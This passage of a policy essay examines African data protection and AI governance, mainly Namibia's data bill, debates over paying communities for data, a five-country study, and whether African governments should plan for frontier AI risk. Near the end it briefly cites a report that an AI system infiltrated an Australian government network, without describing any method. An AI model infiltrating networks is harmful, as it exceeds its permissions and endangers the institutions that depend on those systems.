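Namibia has been working on the bill since about 2013. *Securing Data Privacy* (2024), by the law firm ENS, describes a 2023 version, so some of Shilongo's criticism of the earlier draft may no longer apply. In August 2025 the information minister, Emma Theofelus, promised to table the bill the next month (The Brief, *Namibia’s Data Protection Bill to be tabled in September*, 2025). Frederico Links of the Institute for Public Policy Research said that the public had not seen the latest text, and he feared that it still did too little for the rights of data subjects (van der Walt, *Data protection bill returns to parliament*).

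But in January 2026 the ministry was only preparing to resubmit the data protection bill to a cabinet committee, CGTN (2026) reported. Kaira's *Cybercrime bill heads to parliament* later reported, citing budget documents for 2026/27, that the committee had approved the bill and sent it to the justice ministry for review. There is no public sign that parliament had passed it by late 2026. Amutenja's *Cabinet yet to finalise data protection bill* reported that the government announced plans for a biometric identity card while the bill was still with the cabinet committee. Shilongo had complained in 2023 about this order of events, in which institutions collect biometrics before any law governs their use.

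### Payment for data and the Abuja debate

At an AI summit in Abuja on 26 November 2025, Shilongo said that compensation for data need not be solely financial and that communities could also benefit from insights and applications based on their data, according to TechCabal's *Delve into AI*. The Worldcoin ruling gives some support to this view, since cash can push poor people into agreeing to things they don't understand. But it is easier to check that a company has paid a fee than that it has delivered useful insights. A company could also compensate a community with a product it was going to release anyway.

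Mozilla runs a data marketplace called the Mozilla Data Collective. Contributors keep ownership of their datasets, choose who may use them and for what, and set a price if they want one. They receive the full price, and the buyer pays a 5% fee on top. This gives them more of a conservancy's bargaining power than the Community Data Worker would, because they set terms before releasing anything. The marketplace cannot recover data that companies have already copied, and people still have to decide who may sell a language's data and how to divide the money.

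Another speaker in Abuja, Seyi Olufemi of NUBIA AI, said Africans should build their own AI tools and data centres before discussing compensation. Local companies would then keep more of the profits, but the MTC case shows that local ownership does not guarantee customers a choice. Meanwhile, communities would keep giving data away on poor terms.

Timi Olagunju, a partner at The Timeless Practice, argued that regulation tends to favour foreign companies over local startups. He preferred to strengthen existing laws, such as Nigeria's data protection act, and to harmonise rules across regions. Shilongo had argued almost the reverse about Namibia, where she thought the lack of data-sharing rules could help bigger foreign companies undercut local ones. Both effects are plausible, though neither Olagunju nor Shilongo is reported to have given figures. Lighter paperwork for small companies, with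 the same consent rules for everyone, would address much of Olagunju's concern.

Oluwaseun Adepoju of Co-Creation Hub held views closer to Shilongo's and wanted Africans to try data cooperatives. He said South Korea has one data commissioner for every 50 people, a ratio that would require about 50,000 in Namibia.

### The five-country study

In June 2025 Shilongo began leading a six-month study of how five African countries collect, use and protect data. Mozilla and GIZ, Germany's development agency, funded the study, and four researchers chosen from more than 240 applicants carried it out. Shilongo told Aliyu, in *Nigeria’s data protection in focus as Mozilla, GIZ launch Pan-African research*, that good data governance should not "just replicate imported standards".

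The study was part of an effort to help countries put the AU Data Policy Framework into national law, which the 2024 open letter also called for. The framework aims to create a common African data space and compatible national rules, in economies that respect human rights (Mozilla Foundation and GIZ's *Data Governance in Africa Research Fund*). Shilongo has pointed out that it also acknowledges the historical injustices that hold some communities back. These aims can conflict, because the more freely data moves between countries, the harder it is for a village to control who uses its recordings.

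| Country | Researcher | Subject | Reported so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | Mardiya Siba Yahaya | Women trading in informal markets | Policy is vague about its effect on ordinary people |
| Nigeria | Solomon Okedara | Enforcement of data protection | Private companies face monitoring; government bodies avoid accountability |
| Kenya | Mary Gichuki | Data policies in the financial sector | 38 African countries have data protection laws; 29 have access-to-information laws |
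| Zambia | Emsie Erastus | How regulators balance public and private interests | No findings |
| Eswatini | Emsie Erastus | How commercial goals affect human rights | No findings |

No full report from the study is publicly known, so nobody outside the project can check how the researchers reached their conclusions. The Nigerian result comes from Namundjembo's *New study aims to reform Africa’s data policies*, an article about the project's launch, so it was probably preliminary. The Ghanaian and Kenyan results come from a presentation in Windhoek in September 2025, which Dwight Links covered in *Data Governance from an African Perspective*.

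Okedara's finding matters for Namibia, where the minister would appoint the board of the supervisory authority, which the draft bill describes as independent. A Community Data Worker with a complaint against a ministry would rely on that board to act against the government. Using the idea elsewhere faces a different obstacle because, by Gichuki's count, at most 29 African countries have both of the laws that Shilongo wanted to connect.

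## African policy priorities and the attention given to frontier risk

Most African governments have few officials who can write AI policy, so taking up one subject tends to push out another. The problems Shilongo lists as urgent are social and economic harms, and she and her co-authors think existing laws could deal with some of them. Other African researchers also want governments to prepare for frontier risk, the danger that the most capable AI systems will cause severe harm through misuse or loss of human control.

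### Shilongo's priorities

In her October 2023 essay on journalism, Shilongo called for African policies that respond to job loss, automated discrimination and a widening digital divide. She also wanted them to address the dependence that comes with AI, such as gaps in infrastructure and skills, and foreign rules on moving data across borders. She did not rank these problems or say how much a government should spend on each.

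Shilongo warned that governments should not use AI as "a front for their failure" to provide basic services such as education and healthcare. She blamed hype for the belief that every social problem has a technical fix. If a health ministry bought a diagnostic chatbot for a district whose clinic has no nurse, the minister could announce progress, but patients would still have nobody to treat them. Her warning still allows the use of AI in clinics, provided that it doesn't replace spending on things people need more.

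She also saw a danger in badly written regulation, such as a data protection law without a press exemption, which could criminalize journalists who expose state surveillance. She therefore asked governments to resolve the conflict between privacy and access to information.

In general, though, Shilongo wants more rules for technology companies. In *Why Regulations Will Help, Not Harm, Namibia's Tech Ecosystem*, an article for The Namibian apparently written in 2023, she argued that local firms would benefit too. She wanted the law to make companies collect only the data they need, tell customers what they collect and why, and answer for any harm. People at a workshop she had attended worried that regulation might deter foreign investors, which she called a valid fear because many Namibian start-ups are short of money.

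Shilongo's main business example was Lefa, a Namibian transport service that already collects only the personal information it needs. She did not explain how a law would help Lefa, but it might do so by holding foreign rivals such as inDriver and Yango to the same standard. A single company is also weak evidence that regulation helps an industry grow.

The case for involving users is stronger. After a Supreme Court ruling on same-sex marriage, the company behind the dating app Grindr noticed a jump in new Namibian profiles, and people suspected that some were fakes meant to identify and expose queer users. Shilongo thought companies could reduce such dangers by involving queer Namibians in product design.

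### What twelve countries already had

The 2024 review by Plantinga and colleagues contains the fullest argument for using existing law. Shilongo and Paul Plantinga designed the study, and he and two others did the searching.

The team used the policy areas in UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on AI ethics as a checklist. They searched government websites and legal databases for relevant documents, mostly from 2018 to 2023. They then searched those documents for words connected with algorithms, automation and intelligence, and read the useful documents closely. Research partners worked in ten of the countries, mainly in southern and eastern Africa, and the team added Benin and Egypt for balance.

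The review did not examine whether anyone had carried out the policies, a serious limit that it acknowledges. It also left out court decisions and the health sector. The review can therefore show that a country has a rule, but not whether the rule works.

Three of their examples could be useful for AI:

- **Electronic transactions.** Botswana's 2014 law recognises contracts between a person and an automated system, or between two automated systems. It generally holds whoever had the system programmed responsible for its messages.
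- **Banking.** Many African banks have procedures for checking the models they use, for example to estimate financial risk. New international rules after the financial crisis encouraged this.
- **Environmental assessment.** South Africa has a code that lists approved models for predicting how air pollution spreads. Applicants must give officials enough information to judge the results, and people affected by a project can object.

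A welfare ministry that plans to score benefit claims with software could borrow from the pollution code by approving the software before use, publishing the method and letting claimants challenge the result. This would not require a new AI agency, but the ministry would need staff who can tell a good model from a bad one.

Old rules can also leave gaps. Zambia's data protection law gives people a right to human intervention when a decision about them is fully automated. But South Africa's credit bureaus state in their industry code that they don't provide credit decisions, or the basis for them, under the credit regulations. If a regulator elsewhere accepted that reasoning, a right against automated decisions might not cover a credit score that leads a lender to refuse someone a loan.

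The team used such examples to argue for policy learning, which means drawing on experience from existing laws, other sectors and other countries when making new policy. They were wary of AI exceptionalism, the view that AI differs so much from earlier technology that it needs its own laws and institutions. They thought this view could lead governments to duplicate regulators, rely more on consultants and leave policy to a small elite. Shilongo's 2022 UNESCO study had already looked at how existing law in southern Africa applies to AI.

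The team left open the possibility of AI-specific law. They found it "hard to say" how much special treatment for AI is justified, and wanted governments to check what they already have before deciding.

### Doubting exceptionalism and dismissing frontier risk

Exceptionalism is a view about which laws and institutions AI needs, while frontier risk concerns how much damage AI could do. A government could take the danger of an AI-assisted attack on its banks very seriously and make its central bank responsible for dealing with it, or it could think such attacks unlikely and still create an AI ministry to deal with biased hiring software.

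At least two researchers have contributed both to work that questions exceptionalism and to work that makes proposals on severe risk. Plantinga and Michael Gastrow, who wrote the twelve-country review with Shilongo, also worked on *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), a later white paper that calls for a dedicated African AI safety institute. Shilongo is not among its authors and has made no known public statement on frontier risk. Her 2023 list of priorities doesn't establish her position, since she offered it as a set of examples.

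### Whether frontier risk is a distraction

Shilongo worried that hype about AI would draw governments' attention away from schools and clinics. With Plantinga and colleagues, she also warned that it could divert investment from basic data governance. Neither concern is specifically about frontier risk.

Segun and colleagues fear that powerful governments will concentrate on the technical side of AI safety and overlook AI's social and economic effects, to which Africa is more vulnerable. They do not measure how governments divide their time or money.

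There is little sign that safety work of any kind was crowding out other subjects within Africa. Segun and colleagues report that the Global Index on Responsible AI found activity on AI safety, accuracy and reliability between November 2021 and November 2023 in 11 of the 41 African countries it covered. That count probably overstates the attention to frontier risk, because an ordinary policy on accuracy would qualify. The complaint about crowding out is more plausible for international meetings, where richer countries have had more control over the agenda.

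The opposing argument is that severe risks will reach Africa whether or not its governments discuss them. Segun and colleagues say the dangers may be worse there because countries have fewer resources and are already vulnerable. They cite work on highly capable AI by Cecil Abungu and others. Abungu is also a co-author of their paper.

In September 2026, South Africa's central bank governor, Lesetja Kganyago, urged African countries to build stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. He pointed to reports that an AI system had infiltrated an Australian government network, according to Channel Africa's *SARB Governor warns cyberattacks could trigger next global financial crisis*. His warning deserves attention because a central bank has to keep payments working, but the short article doesn't estimate how likely such a crisis is.

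Cyberattacks also make it harder to treat frontier risk and basic services as separate priorities. allAfrica's *Cybersecurity Is the Infrastructure Africa Is Forgetting to Build* (2026) describes a June 2024 ransomware attack on South Africa's National Health Laboratory Service that cut off patient records and forced hospitals to cancel surgeries. Nothing indicates that the attackers used AI. But if AI makes such attacks easier, a health ministry that ignores frontier risk may fail to provide the basic services Shilongo wants from it.

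Job loss was also on her list in 2023, and how much of it occurs depends partly on how capable the leading models become. Segun and colleagues point to Kenya's almost two million digital workers and to a customer-service chatbot at the telecoms company MTN. But their evidence is mostly about exposure and does not show how many Africans have lost work.

### An African safety agenda

Segun and colleagues want governments to deal with present and severe harms together. They group African concerns under three categories taken from the 2025 International AI Safety Report.

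| Category | Risks they list | One of their examples |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Surveillance and election interference; manipulation of opinion; foreign influence; military and militant use; cybercrime; abuse of women and girls | OpenAI banned accounts that used ChatGPT to try to influence Ghana's presidential election |
| Malfunction | Unreliable systems; bias | Facial analysis software had an error rate of 34.7% for dark-skinned women and 0.8% for light-skinned men |
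| Systemic risks | Job loss; environmental damage | About 15,000 tons of electronic waste reach one landfill in Accra |

Most of Shilongo's concerns fit in this list. The paper gives much less space to the most extreme risks. Under a heading that includes "loss of control", Segun and colleagues discuss drones, armed groups that might seize AI-enabled weapons, and extremist propaganda, but not an AI system that acts against the wishes of the people running it. The paper therefore combines present harms with misuse more successfully than with loss of control.

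They make five proposals:

- base AI policy on human rights, with protection for the most vulnerable people
- set up an African AI safety institute to test models, study risks and represent African concerns abroad
- teach the public, students and officials about AI and its dangers
- build early warning systems for deepfakes and disinformation, with tests in more than 25 African languages
- hold an annual AU forum on AI safety and security, which would also negotiate with technology companies

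The language tests are probably the best example of work that serves both aims. They could help moderators catch incitement in Kiswahili or Oromo, and evaluators could use similar material to check whether a powerful model's safeguards work in those languages.

The institute would be harder to build. It would need outside computing power to test the most capable models, because Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, and it would need developers' permission to test unreleased ones. Segun and colleagues do not estimate what their proposals would cost or say which should come first, so a finance minister who could afford only one would still have to choose between addressing present harms and future ones.

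The AU has accepted part of this agenda. According to Segun and colleagues, its Continental AI Strategy recognises societal, ethical, security and legal challenges, and the eleventh area of action covers technical standards for safety and security. There, the AU asks governments to develop rules for "advanced and complex AI Systems" and calls for an annual safety conference and an expert group on peace and security. It has since appointed experts to advise it on peace, security and governance. Segun and colleagues criticise the strategy for giving little emphasis to technical safeguards.

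### The encryption warning of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they are not confined to any one country. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that newer "post-quantum" standards were unaffected. They withheld their methods but warned that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research.

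The fairly ordinary remedy is for banks, ministries and software companies to replace old encryption with encryption that meets published standards. Central banks and cybersecurity agencies can tell them to do so. Segun and colleagues report that 39 African countries already have cybersecurity or cybercrime laws. This supports Shilongo and her co-authors, because a government would only lose time by waiting for an AI law before acting.

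The laws in the twelve-country review mostly apply to systems already in use, and none of its examples would give an African regulator information about what an unreleased model in a foreign laboratory can do. A duty to warn other governments about dangerous capabilities would need new agreements, although these could follow security researchers' long practice of reporting software flaws privately. Some exceptionalism therefore seems justified for information about frontier models, even if existing agencies make the repairs.

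As of late 2026, AI agents carry out long tasks with little human direction, so one of the review's arguments is also out of date. Plantinga and colleagues warned that talk of controlling "intelligent" technology could create an "impression of autonomy that is not there". That was sensible advice about much of the software African governments were buying in 2023, but policymakers who assume today's agents lack autonomy will miss real dangers.

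Botswana's law shows where old rules may need changing. The person behind an automated system can escape responsibility for its messages by proving that the system "did not properly execute such programming". This made sense for software that followed written instructions, but an AI agent can do something nobody instructed it to do, and its owner might then use the exception to avoid paying. Parliament could close the gap with a short amendment instead of a separate AI act.

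The case also bears on representation. Anthropic and OpenAI reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Martin (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels (*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). On 2 December, the Bank of England told lenders to adopt post-quantum cryptography as soon as possible (PYMNTS, *Bank of England Presses Lenders to Adopt Post-Quantum Cryptography Fast*, 2026). The first public US warning came the same day, though the report does not link the two. In South Africa, Grootes (2026) described reading the news on Reuters (*When AI Comes for encryption, even the maths-phobic should worry*).

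No public report describes an African government receiving advance notice, but officials would probably have kept any such notice secret.

Britain got its information through a security partnership, so its seats at AI summits and in other international bodies may have made no difference. More African seats would not necessarily have brought an earlier warning. African governments that want earlier warnings would have to ask the United States and the companies directly, perhaps through the computer incident response teams that some countries already have.

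The best argument against telling more governments is that each new recipient makes a leak more likely, and attackers who learned even the name of a weak algorithm would know where to look. Governments could instead receive a confidential deadline for replacing their systems, without the mathematics. How much that would help depends on how long the work takes. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027. Foreign suppliers will probably update most African phones and browsers, but banks and ministries with their own systems will need engineers, and Shilongo's 2023 list already included the shortage of skills.
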